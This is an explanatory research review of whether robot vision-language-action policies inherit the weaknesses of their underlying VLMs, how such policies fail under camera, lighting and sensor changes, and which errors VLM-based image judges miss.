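To build a robot policy, developers take a pretrained VLM and attach an action component that turns the VLM's internal vectors into movements. They then train the policy on demonstrations, often recordings of a person steering the robot remotely. Each example pairs camera images and an instruction with the movements that followed, and the policy learns to predict those movements. It usually predicts a short series of them at once, called an action chunk.

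Designs differ in the action component and in how much of the VLM they retrain. OpenVLA outputs movements as tokens, much as a VLM outputs words. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a separate network that starts from random numbers and uses the VLM's vectors to refine them into an action chunk. Some developers retrain the whole VLM, while others freeze it (leave it unchanged) and train only the action component.

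One hypothesis is that a robot policy inherits its VLM's blind spots, so when the VLM can't find an object, the robot moves to the wrong place. The rival hypothesis is that, after robot training, the policy's failures no longer follow from the VLM's. Training may overwrite the VLM's abilities, or the policy may learn to bypass them, for example by memorising where the arm goes in each familiar scene.

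Training a vision-language model on robot data can destroy its ability to answer questions. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the VLM extracted from π0.5 and found that it answered 0.9% of spatial questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. A score that far below chance probably means that the model no longer produces usable answers, so the score doesn't measure what the model can still see.

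### Nine models in one policy design

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the inheritance hypothesis by building each of nine VLMs into the same policy design. They added one trainable token after the image and the instruction, and a small network that converts this token's final vector into an action chunk. These additions make up less than 1% of the policy. They then trained the whole policy, including the VLM. The policy received a single small image and no information about the arm's position, so it could not use that position to infer its next movement.

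The experiments used three simulated benchmarks. In Calvin, the policy trains on three versions of a table and attempts sequences of five tasks on a fourth version with different colours. In SimplerEnv-Bridge, it trains on recordings of a real robot and makes 24 attempts at each of four simulated tasks. LIBERO-10 has ten long tasks, and the policy makes 50 attempts at each. The table shows six of the nine models.

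| VLM | Parameters, with action component | Calvin (tasks completed out of 5) | SimplerEnv-Bridge | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 billion | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

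The researchers compared these results with each VLM's general ability, which they measured for the Qwen models as the average of 18 published benchmark scores. The correlation with robot success was 0.839 on Calvin, -0.358 on SimplerEnv-Bridge and -0.194 on LIBERO-10.

Nine models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and both negative values are compatible with a true correlation of about +0.4. On SimplerEnv-Bridge, each model made only 96 attempts, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, while the best and worst models were less than 16 points apart. The ability scores for Kosmos and PaliGemma are also rough estimates from fewer tests. Even the strong correlation on Calvin mostly reflects the difference between the Qwen models and the other three, since the smallest Qwen model did best. General question-answering scores were therefore a poor guide for choosing among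 these VLMs, but the study doesn't show that a VLM's abilities are irrelevant.

The policies depended heavily on what the VLM had learned. When the researchers trained the Qwen2.5-VL-3B policy from random starting values, its Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 1.38 and its success rate on SimplerEnv-Bridge fell from 48.0% to 15.8%.

Standard benchmarks may measure the wrong abilities. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed eight of the VLMs and measured how far scenes that a model encodes similarly also call for similar arm movements. This measure had a correlation of 0.681 with success on SimplerEnv, compared with -0.154 for question-answering scores, though a sample of eight models again leaves much uncertainty.

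#### Teaching the VLM about robot scenes first

Correcting a VLM's weaknesses may not help a robot policy built on it, which suggests that policies don't simply inherit those weaknesses. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on "embodied" questions, such as those about pointing, distance and robot scenes, before making it into a policy. The VLM improved by about 20% at pointing, 15% on a spatial test and 60% on questions about robot recordings. But no policy built on a retrained VLM beat the policy built on the original VLM on the Calvin benchmark. The retrained 3-billion-parameter versions scored 3.76 to 3.85, against 3.86 for the original, and the 7-billion versions scored 3.88 to 3.98, against 4.06. These losses are small, so the result is better evidence that retraining didn't help than that it did harm.

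Testing on Calvin alone is not enough, because the same training can help on one benchmark and hurt on another. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B on seven kinds of embodied question and tested the resulting robot policies on three benchmarks. With a simple action component, every kind of question raised success on LIBERO-10, by 0.6 to 4.0 points, and lowered it on SimplerEnv-Bridge, by 1.0 to 8.0 points. Training on locating named objects gave the most consistent results across benchmarks and action components. Training on spatial relations helped very little anywhere.

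#### The visual encoder as the bottleneck

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also froze parts of the VLM during robot training. With a frozen visual encoder, the Qwen2.5-VL-7B policy fell from 4.06 to 2.82 on Calvin, and the PaliGemma-1 policy fell from 3.51 to 0.50. Freezing the word embeddings, the vectors that represent the instruction's words, made little difference. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck is vision, not language, although they left the rest of the language model trainable. Larger images did not help, so a lack of image detail does not explain the problem.

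One possible explanation was that VLMs learn from real photographs, while the tests were simulated. To check this, the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict a robot's actions from real images, then built policies on it with the vision encoder frozen. Success on SimplerEnv-Bridge was 27.6% without this extra training, 28.0% when only the language part received it, and 45.7% when the encoder received it too. The encoder therefore needed to learn features useful for movement, and seeing more real images was not enough. However, the extra training used the same robot recordings as the policy, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with that robot and its tasks.

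The harm from a frozen encoder may also depend on the action component. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) froze the entire VLM but added a much larger, 32-layer action component. Their policies averaged between 90.7% and 96.1% on LIBERO. The benchmarks differ, but this suggests that frozen features can contain much of what a robot needs, and that a very small action component may be unable to extract it. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports that the visual signals most useful for action often peak in layers well before the final visual output, which may explain the difficulty.

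Retraining the encoder can also give a robot a blind spot that its original VLM did not have. *MAPS* (2025) describes earlier research in which robot training left an encoder producing coarse, nearly uniform depth maps.

### Encoded but not in control

In most robot datasets, each scene comes with one task, so a policy can often infer the task from the scene alone. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions completed 44.6% of simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them.

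In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same but asked robot policies for a different object that was visible and within reach. They tested π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and two policies based on video prediction. In simulation, π0.5 went for the requested object in 13.0% of trials and for the original target in 86.5%. The other three went for the requested object in less than 2% of trials. Two policies also ran on real robots, where π0.5 went for the requested object in 10.8% of trials and GR00T in 4.2%.

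The policies did respond to language. When an unrelated sentence replaced the instruction, π0.5's success on LIBERO's Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. On the Goal tasks, which share one scene and differ only in the instruction, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. Jiang and colleagues also converted the policies' intermediate vectors into the actions they would produce. Naming another visible object in the instruction changed these actions, but less than an unrelated sentence did.

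They then trained probes on the vectors for the instruction. The probes recovered the requested object almost perfectly in π0.5 and GR00T, both before and after training on the test tasks, so the policies had not lost the object's name. But recovering the name from these vectors is an easy test, because they come from the words that name the object. It doesn't show that the policies had located the object in the image.

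Jiang and colleagues investigated why the name had so little effect. By one measure of attention, the instruction contributed about a quarter of the input to π0.5's actions on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot. After training on the test tasks, the instruction vectors grouped more by scene and less by requested object. These findings are correlations, and the researchers do not claim to have established a cause.

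#### Blocking one route at a time

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, provide causal evidence by moving the object and blocking connections inside π0.5. An instruction can affect the arm by two routes:

- **Through the image:** the visual tokens draw on the instruction, which helps mark the named object, and the action component reads those tokens.
- **Directly:** the action component reads the words of the instruction itself.

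In 200 trials, the unmodified π0.5 policy reached the moved object 29 times and usually went to where the object had been during training. With the image route blocked, it never reached the object. With the direct route blocked, it reached the object 64 times. The policy was therefore using the image, but the words also triggered a memorised destination that usually overrode it. When the object was in its usual place, the policy still reached it in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked, so a standard test would not reveal this conflict.

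The researchers then strengthened the image route and suppressed the direct one while the policy ran, without retraining it. On a benchmark with moved objects, task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

Jiang and colleagues attribute π0.5's habit to the scene, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues find that the instruction selects a remembered place. Both explanations could be right if the original target stood where the newly requested object had been during training, but neither study settles this.

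Policies built on the same VLM can also inherit different abilities. In PaliGemma, attention from an object's name follows the object when it moves. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that π0.5 kept this ability, but two related policies, π0 and π0-FAST, lost it during general robot training.

### Does the route from the VLM matter?

In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) designed a policy called w²VLA to address this problem. It keeps the VLM frozen and splits each command into an object and a skill. The VLM compares the object's name with each patch of the image to produce a heat map, which shows the action component where to act. The skill's name, such as "rotate", enters the policy separately after this step. A second frozen encoder supplies visual detail, but training hides this detail half the time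 so that the policy can't use an object's appearance to guess the skill.

A real robot learned two skills, each on its own object, and was then tested with the objects swapped. For example, it learned to rotate a carrot and push back a banana, and then had to rotate the banana. Each attempt earned up to three points, for the right object, the right skill and a completed task.

| Policy | Score on practised pairs | Score on swapped pairs |
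|---|---|---|
| w²VLA | 95.1% | 91.7% |
| π0.5 | 95.8% | 38.2% |
| OTTER | 93.8% | 30.6% |

All three policies usually chose the right object, but π0.5 and OTTER then performed the skill they had practised on that object instead of the one requested. OTTER used the same frozen VLM as w²VLA, so the VLM's vision doesn't explain why OTTER did worse. But routing alone doesn't explain w²VLA's gain. In one of the four scenarios, w²VLA scored 94.4% on swapped pairs, but 58.3% without the hidden visual detail and 55.6% when the skill entered before the location.

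Because w²VLA relies so directly on the VLM, it also inherits the VLM's failures. In LIBERO, the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box, and the VLM's heat map could not locate it. A policy with a retrained VLM can memorise that this box matches the words "cream cheese", but w²VLA can't. Its LIBERO tests therefore used the objects' true outlines from the simulator.

With this help, w²VLA completed 88.6% of the standard tasks. Its success rate fell by less than two points when LIBERO-Plus, a set of altered versions of those tasks, changed the lighting or background or added image noise. When the camera moved, it fell to 9.8%, while π0.5 fell from 96.9% to 72.0% and OTTER from 77.2% to 49.1%. Since w²VLA was given the exact pixels of the target, a failure to recognise the object can't explain the drop. It had learned which arm movement goes with each position in the image, which holds only for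 the original camera position. The researchers suggest converting the heat map into 3D positions relative to the robot, but have not tested this.

### What a question-answering score predicts

Chen, Huang and colleagues compared question-answering accuracy with policy success in the same simulated household scenes. Across 14 manipulation tasks, the two had rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.71, far stronger than most of those in *VLM4VLA*. However, *VLM4VLA* compares VLMs with each other, whereas this study compares tasks. Scenes that are harder to answer questions about may also have harder robot tasks, even if misreading the scene doesn't cause the robot to fail. The researchers found little correlation for navigation.

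The basic policy, which had a frozen VLM, succeeded in 41.6% of trials with new layouts and only 16.1% when the instruction named a new target in a familiar layout. Marking the correct target on the image raised these rates to 60.3% and 38.0%. Many of the errors therefore came from failing to identify the target, but the policy often failed even with the target marked.

A much stronger VLM may help most in unfamiliar conditions. In *ScaleVLA*, a policy built on a frozen 552-billion-parameter VLM succeeded in 45.1% of altered LIBERO tasks, compared with 22.8% to 31.3% for policies built on VLMs of 2 to 32 billion parameters. Size may not be the only reason, because the largest VLM also came from a different family and received more input tokens, and success did not rise steadily with size among the smaller ones.

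A VLM's weakness on some kind of question is therefore a poor predictor of how a robot will do on a task it has practised in a fixed scene, where retraining or a memorised movement may make up for the weakness. It matters more when the robot must find a named object in a new place, especially if its policy depends on a frozen VLM. A good score can't rule out the opposite failure, in which the VLM locates the object but the arm goes somewhere else. To detect that, a developer has to move the object or change the instruction and watch where the arm goes.

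## Which ordinary changes of scene and camera make robots fail?

Robots at work encounter small changes that their training did not cover, such as a bumped camera, an arm bolted to a different table or a mug left beside the object the robot has to pick up. Almost all the evidence on such changes comes from simulation, where researchers can alter one thing and keep the rest of the scene identical. The main exception is a small set of trials in which researchers disabled the cameras of a real arm.

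### Why high LIBERO scores mislead

LIBERO, the benchmark used in most of these tests, gives a simulated arm 40 household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. They come in four suites of ten: Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks. Most policies take images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. A program checks whether the task succeeded.

The best policies complete more than 95% of these tasks. But they were trained on the same tasks, with the same camera position and starting pose and similar object positions, so a policy can score well by memorising movements. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *LIBERO-Plus*. When they deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, did about as well as before on the Object suite, though much worse on the long tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene,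 success fell almost to zero. In one example, the instruction named the butter, but the arm fetched the alphabet soup. Jiang and colleagues later measured the same behaviour in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

### Seven kinds of change

Fei and colleagues altered LIBERO's tasks in seven ways and tested ten policies, which completed 90.6% of the unaltered tasks on average.

| Change | What the researchers altered | Average success | Lowest and highest policy |
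|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Distance, position and direction of the fixed camera | 28.5% | 0.3%, 66.4% |
| Starting pose | The arm's joint angles at the start | 30.5% | 4.1%, 50.3% |
| Image noise | Blur, fog or distortion | 50.8% | 12.2%, 79.4% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target in a new position | 60.9% | 31.6%, 77.1% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 61.0% | 4.4%, 91.6% |
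| Instruction | Longer or less direct wording | 65.3% | 26.8%, 83.6% |
| Background | Textures of the walls, table or floor | 67.5% | 14.5%, 92.5% |

The researchers moved the camera up to twice as far away and by as much as 75 degrees around the scene, so the 28.5% doesn't show the effect of a slight knock to the camera. Four of the ten policies are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, so the averages also give that design extra weight.

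A wrist camera makes robots much less likely to fail when the viewpoint changes. With a changed viewpoint, OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7% of tasks, but a version without the wrist camera completed 16.8%. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its close-up of the target stays the same when someone moves the fixed camera. It also seems to help when the lighting changes. Lighting changes lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 11 points, compared with 50 to 72 points for three policies that use only the fixed camera.

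Fei and colleagues trace several failures to the policy getting the target's location wrong. This happened after camera moves, with new shadows, in blurred images, and when the policy mistook a nearby object for the plate. They show examples but no counts. The policy doesn't output an estimate of the object's location, so this diagnosis relies on watching the arm. With a new starting pose, they describe the arm planning a poor path instead, so this change, which caused the second-largest drop in the table, may have little to do with vision.

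### Knocked cameras and shifted bases

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware and set-up, in eleven ways and at five levels of severity. Without these changes, six of the nine policies completed 95% to 98% of episodes, and the other three completed 84% to 92%.

Eight of the policies ran on all four suites. Together they completed 93.2% of unaltered episodes, 91.4% at the mildest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. These are some of the results at the middle level:

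| Change at the middle level | Success |
|---|---|
| Fixed camera moved 20 degrees around the scene and 20% nearer or further | 44.8% |
| Fixed camera turned by 10 degrees | 59.6% |
| Robot's base shifted by 5 cm and turned by 10 degrees | 69.2% |
| Every movement command rotated by 10 degrees | 75.2% |
| Wrist camera turned by 4 degrees and shifted by 1 cm | 89.0% |
| Noise of about 1 cm in the hand position reported to the policy | 93.1% |

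Moving the fixed camera lowered success the most here, except at the two highest levels, where other faults lowered it more. Success fell to 15.3% when the control program ran at a quarter of its usual rate, and to 27.9% when commands were rotated by 25 degrees.

Even a small camera shift can make some policies fail much more often. Moving the camera by 5 degrees and 5% of its distance cut X-VLA's success rate on the Object suite from 97.8% to 37.6% but hardly changed it on the Goal suite. A developer who tested only on the Goal suite could have missed the drop.

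Objects missing from the moved camera's view can't explain the large drops in success. Cui and colleagues found that a needed object stayed out of view in about 5% of the episodes with camera changes. On the Goal suite at the second-highest level, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 23% of episodes even though every needed object was in view.

### Covered and blurred images

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies under 22 changes. The most harmful was blocking part of the image, as a hand or a dirty lens might, which neither of the other two benchmarks does. With patches over 10%, 20% or 40% of the image, the policies kept on average 32.7% of their normal success rate. With extra objects on the table, the least harmful change, they kept 78.0%.

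Blur affected policies very differently. π0.5 kept 67.0% of its normal success under mild motion blur and 0.5% under strong blur, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three strengths. TBD-VLA's result is odd, because a policy that loses a third of its successes under mild blur should lose more under strong blur. Something else in the altered runs may have lowered the scores, so the ranking of the changes by how much harm they did is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

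The two benchmarks also gave different results for errors in the arm's own position reading. Noise in this reading barely lowered success in LIBERO-RIG, but in LIBERO-MOR noise in the gripper's reported position cut success to 39.1% of normal. Where the noise enters could explain the difference. Cui and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT completed 96.0% of tasks when only the policy received a reading with 2 cm of noise, and 47.0% when the program that moves the arm received it. The noise in Chen and colleagues' tests may also have reached that program, but neither team tested this.

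### Positional blind spots

An average over many scenes can hide the fact that an irrelevant object is harmless in most places and harmful in a few. An, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, kept the task, the instruction, the target and the camera fixed and moved only one irrelevant object around the table. If $p(z)$ is the chance of failure with the object at position $z$, and $\bar p$ is the average over all positions, a positional blind spot is a connected region where

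$$p(z) \ge \bar p + \delta$$

for some chosen margin $\delta$. All five policies had such regions. Their overall failure rates with the extra object ranged from 15% to 58% across LIBERO and a second simulated benchmark, VLA-Arena.

To find the regions, An and colleagues divided the table into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and ran the policy 20 times with the object in each cell, for 980 runs in all. They then compared two explanations of the results: one failure rate for the whole table, or a higher rate inside the cell than outside it. With $c$ failures in $n$ runs, and observed failure rates $p$, the score of a cell is

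$$\text{LLR} = \log \frac{p_{\text{in}}^{c_{\text{in}}}(1-p_{\text{in}})^{n_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{in}}}\; p_{\text{out}}^{c_{\text{out}}}(1-p_{\text{out}})^{n_{\text{out}}-c_{\text{out}}}}{p_{\text{all}}^{c_{\text{all}}}(1-p_{\text{all}})^{n_{\text{all}}-c_{\text{all}}}},$$

or zero if the cell is no worse than the rest. Suppose the policy fails in 30% of runs elsewhere. A cell with 7 failures in 20 then scores about 0.1, and a cell with 18 failures in 20 scores about 15.5. The method reports the seven highest-scoring cells.

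The reported cells covered, on average, 82% of the blind spots found by a search with about ten times as many runs, and 64% of the reported area was inside those blind spots. The method always reports seven cells, however small the blind spot is. For UniVLA, the cells covered the whole blind spot, but only 29% of the reported area was inside it.

An and colleagues then steered the robot by hand through successful runs with the object in the reported cells, and trained each policy further on recordings of these runs. On LIBERO, the failure rate fell from 27% to 4% for π0 and from 31% to 16% for π0.5. Across all policies and both benchmarks, it fell by between 40% and 85%.

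These may not be failures of vision. The object may stand in the arm's way, which the researchers did not test for. Obstruction does not seem to be the whole explanation, because different policies failed in different regions and the recordings show that the robot can do the task with the object there. But a policy that sees the object well and has never learned to steer around it would fail in the same way.

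### Black and frozen cameras

Cameras can also stop working. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two such faults in π0.5 and GR00T. In a blackout, the policy receives a black image from one camera. In a freeze, it keeps receiving the last image from before the fault. The table gives results for the Spatial suite when the wrist camera failed at the start, as shares of 150 episodes.

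| Outcome | π0.5, black | π0.5, frozen | GR00T, black | GR00T, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 21.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Joint moved faster than its limit | 0.0% | 38.0% | 3.3% | 82.0% |
| Sustained contact force above 100 newtons | 0.0% | 36.0% | 3.3% | 28.0% |

Both faults make GR00T fail nearly every attempt, so task completion rates alone don't show that the freeze is far more dangerous. With π0.5, the freeze also raised the share of episodes in which the robot pushed another object more than 2 cm, from 5.3% to 42.7%.

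The commands suggest why. A black image immediately changed the arm's direction and made its movements smaller. With a frozen wrist image, the arm moved almost normally for the first second, but after two and a half seconds its direction was unrelated to the one it would have taken with a working camera. Presumably the arm keeps correcting its position towards a target that never appears to get closer.

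When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object more often with a black image (4.0% of episodes) than with a frozen one (2.0%). A version of π0.5 that received no reading of the robot's arm position dropped it in 28.7% of episodes during a blackout.

#### Trials on a real arm

Suh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with π0.5 on a real WidowX arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. The robot succeeded in all ten attempts with working cameras, nine when the scene camera was black and five when it was frozen. It failed every time the wrist camera was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera, the robot touched something it should not have, which a test that records only the block's final position would miss.

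Ten attempts per condition are enough to show only large differences. The wrist camera was important, as it was in simulation, but frozen images no longer consistently pushed joints towards their limits.

### Misreading or memorised movement?

A robot that reaches for the wrong spot may have misjudged the object's position, or it may be repeating a movement from training, and the two failures look alike to an observer.

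Fei and colleagues found that adding irrelevant objects reduced five policies' performance only slightly, while moving the target reduced it much more. They conclude that the policies had memorised positions. However, a policy that looks for the target and misjudges its new position would produce the same result. Zhang, Li and colleagues provide stronger evidence of memorisation. They blocked connections inside π0.5 and showed that the instruction triggered a remembered destination.

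These policies rely on seeing the objects, not just on memory. Suh and colleagues made the objects invisible to one camera while leaving them in place. When the objects disappeared from the wrist camera's image, success fell from about 95% to below 3%, even though the scene camera still showed them. When they disappeared from the scene camera's image, success fell to between 36% and 57%. Part of the drop may have occurred because an image without objects is unfamiliar to the policy.

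Cui and colleagues withdrew a claim that some policies had memorised a path, for a related reason. Those policies had succeeded in episodes where the moved camera could not see a needed object, but the wrist camera was still working normally and could have guided the arm.

A third kind of failure can occur when a robot's movement commands are altered, even if the model has not misread the scene or memorised a path. When Cui and colleagues rotated every command by 10 degrees, success fell to 75.2%, although the starting image was unchanged. X-VLA averaged 96.8% across five levels of rotation, from 2 to 25 degrees, compared with 97.6% with unaltered commands. It may be able to correct the remaining error at each step because it outputs the position the hand should reach, whereas most of the other models output a small step from the current position.

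The coordinates in which a policy plans its movements may also affect how well it handles a camera change. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a policy that first chooses axes to suit the current movement, plans the movement along them and then converts it back to the robot's fixed coordinates. On LIBERO-Plus, it completed 66.0% of tasks with a changed starting pose and 69.7% with a changed camera. The best of the eight policies in their comparison reached 50.3% and 66.4%. Those policies differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of axes. But the result fits Tsagkas and colleagues' finding that a policy given the target's exact outline still failed when the camera moved. Some of the loss after a camera change seems to arise when the policy turns what it sees into a movement.

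### Does training on varied views help?

Further training on varied data helps with the kinds of changes included in that data. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, noise, wording and extra objects. Success with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with a changed starting pose, which the new runs did not include, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The camera angles in training were only 5 degrees away from those in the test, so success might be lower from a view unlike any in training.

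Cui and colleagues independently tested the same retrained policy on their own changes. With the fixed camera moved, it completed an average of 78.7% of tasks across five levels of severity, compared with 59.0% for ordinary OpenVLA-OFT. At the highest level, the figures were 58% and 28%. On changes that the retraining had not covered, including a displaced wrist camera, the two policies' success rates were within 2 percentage points of each other.

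Varied training can also make a model worse at the original tasks. In a pilot study, Cui and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on randomly placed cameras. The model handled camera changes better in the short tasks, but its success on unaltered LIBERO-10 tasks fell to 69%. With a second mixture of training data, it regained most of the lost success but lost most of the improvement on camera changes.

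Training with faulty images works in a similar way. Suh and colleagues replaced one camera's image with black in 20% of π0.5's training examples. Success rose from 2.7% to 53.0% with a frozen scene camera and from 0% to 30.0% with a frozen wrist camera, although the training contained no frozen images. But in a version without position readings, the robot touched things it should have avoided in 10.0% of steps when the wrist camera froze, up from 5.9%.

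A policy can learn to cope with old images in normal operation. To save computing time, some robots run the large VLM only occasionally and reuse its last output in between. In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that refreshing this output every two seconds reduced success on the Spatial suite to 61.4%, compared with 97.5% for a policy trained and run at the same refresh rate. When they trained the policy on outdated views and gave it the age of each view, success recovered to 95.5%.

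All these gains from training come from simulation. They suggest that a developer who knows which changes a robot will face can prepare it for many of them. But a robot that scores well on varied camera views may still fail when someone moves its base.

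## What visual errors do model-based image judges miss?

If an image judge misses an error, the wrong model may top a leaderboard, or training may reward an image generator for drawing people with three arms.

### What these judges grade, and how

Image judges grade text about an image, such as a caption or an answer to a question, by checking it against the image. They also grade generated images by checking them against the prompt. Developers used to grade generated images with fixed formulas, such as the CLIP score, which measures how closely CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt match. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) points out that a CLIP score cannot show whether a drawn molecule obeys the rules of chemical bonding. A developer can ask a VLM that question in words.

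Judges work in three formats:

- single score: the judge sees one output and grades it, for instance from 1 to 5
- pairwise comparison: the judge sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one or calls a tie
- reference-guided scoring: the judge grades an output alongside another that is known to be good

Scoring each image separately takes fewer calls to the judge than comparing pairs when there are many models to rank. In *PixelBench* (2026), a benchmark for pixel art, GPT-6 Astra grades each artwork separately from 0 to 100, and ten human raters provide a check on its grades. Each model submits 100 artworks, so 12 models need 1,200 calls, while comparing every pair of models in both orders would need 13,200. Pairwise judging works well for comparing two versions of one model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026)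 uses it to compare image generators before and after further training. The judge is given each pair of images twice, in opposite orders, because judges tend to favour the image in one position.

Judges agree with people only moderately. For generated images, the survey gives typical rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.75, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) found that the best judges picked the response experts preferred 72% of the time on a mix of tasks, mostly involving text about images. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that on that benchmark's successor, the strongest model reached 75% to 80% and people over 90%. These figures don't show which errors a judge overlooks, so researchers need to test judges on outputs with known errors.

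### FOCUS: one known error at a time

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) built FOCUS, a set of model outputs with known errors. Gemini models produced a good output for each of 600 questions about images and 750 prompts for generating images, then inserted one error into a copy of each output. In one answer, "strawberries" became "raspberries". One kind of image error is misspelled text, such as a shop sign that reads "COEFEE".

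Annotators checked every altered output and discarded errors that were too obvious or made no sense. They separately grouped changes that shouldn't affect the grade, such as a paraphrase. FOCUS contains 4,089 altered outputs, 3,097 with an error and 992 with a harmless change. The errors belong to 39 types, or 40 counting harmless changes as a type.

The annotators kept only subtle errors, so the results don't show how often judges miss an average one. About one in seven of the faulty answers is only vaguer or less complete than the original, such as one with "vehicle" in place of "Tesla". A judge could reasonably give such an answer the same grade as the original.

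Khan and colleagues tested four judges at their highest reasoning settings. In single scoring, a judge missed an error if it gave the faulty output the same score as the original. In a pairwise comparison, it missed the error if it did not choose the original, and with a reference, if it gave the faulty output full marks. The table shows the share of errors missed. The single scores come from a plain prompt, while the pairwise judges compared the outputs on set criteria such as accuracy and completeness.

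| Judge | Answers, single score | Answers, pairwise | Answers, reference | Images, single score | Images, pairwise | Images, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 11.6% | 15.1% | 46.2% | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 15.7% | 18.7% | 53.6% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 14.5% | 19.9% | 53.1% | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6% | 13.7% | 21.8% | 54.8% | 25.9% | 27.8% |

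The criteria mattered most when judges compared two images. With a plain prompt, pairwise judges missed 31.5% to 36.1% of image errors. When judges scored one image at a time, adding a general description of what each score means did not help and sometimes made them worse.

#### Scores that move when nothing is wrong

The three formats define a missed error differently, and the definition for single scores is lenient because any change in the score, even an increase, counts as detecting the error. A judge that gave random scores from 1 to 5 would appear to miss only 20% of errors, whereas one that chose at random between two outputs would miss at least half.

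With the plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its score for 58.4% of the faulty answers and 56.9% of the answers with a harmless change. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 55.9% and 52.2%. Most of these score changes are therefore poor evidence that the judge saw the error. The gap was wider for images, but Qwen still changed its score for 31.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 45.2% of the faulty ones. Single-score judges probably notice fewer errors than the table suggests.

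Scoring each criterion separately seems to improve single scoring, but much of the gain may come from simply having more scores that can change. An error counts as missed only if every relevant score stays the same, so adding scores makes a miss less likely. With separate scores, GPT-5.4 missed 28.2% of errors in answers, down from 44.1%, but the share of harmless changes that moved its scores rose from 52.2% to 71.6%.

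When two outputs were equally good, pairwise judges using set criteria called them a tie in only 11% to 23% of cases. If the judges choose at random in the other cases, those choices should largely cancel out over many comparisons. But a judge that consistently favors one style could rank a model above an equally good rival. A preference for original images over edited ones could also make pairwise judges seem better at detecting errors than they are. If the image editor used to add an error also leaves slight blurring, a judge might choose the original without detecting the error.

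#### Gemini's three roles

A Gemini model missed the fewest errors in every column of the table, but Gemini models had also generated the good answers and images and inserted the errors. Gemini may be the best of the four judges, but it may also give higher scores to outputs in its own family's style, or be better at detecting the kinds of error that Gemini models tend to insert. With separate criteria for single scores, though, Claude missed fewer errors in answers than Gemini (24.6% against 27.8%).

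*MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests image generation from several reference pictures, offers indirect evidence that judges don't strongly favour generators from their own developer. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini as the judge, the same three generators stayed at the top, one from OpenAI and two from Google, although some lower places changed. However, GPT-5.4 used checklists that Gemini had written, and a judge can rank generators over many images without noticing every error. The comparison also doesn't show whether judges overlook errors that they would make themselves.

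#### The hardest errors

When judges scored answers one at a time, they had the most trouble with wrong visible details and with errors of meaning, such as calling a kimono a sari. Comparing two answers side by side helped a lot with both, perhaps because the word that differs shows which detail to check in the picture.

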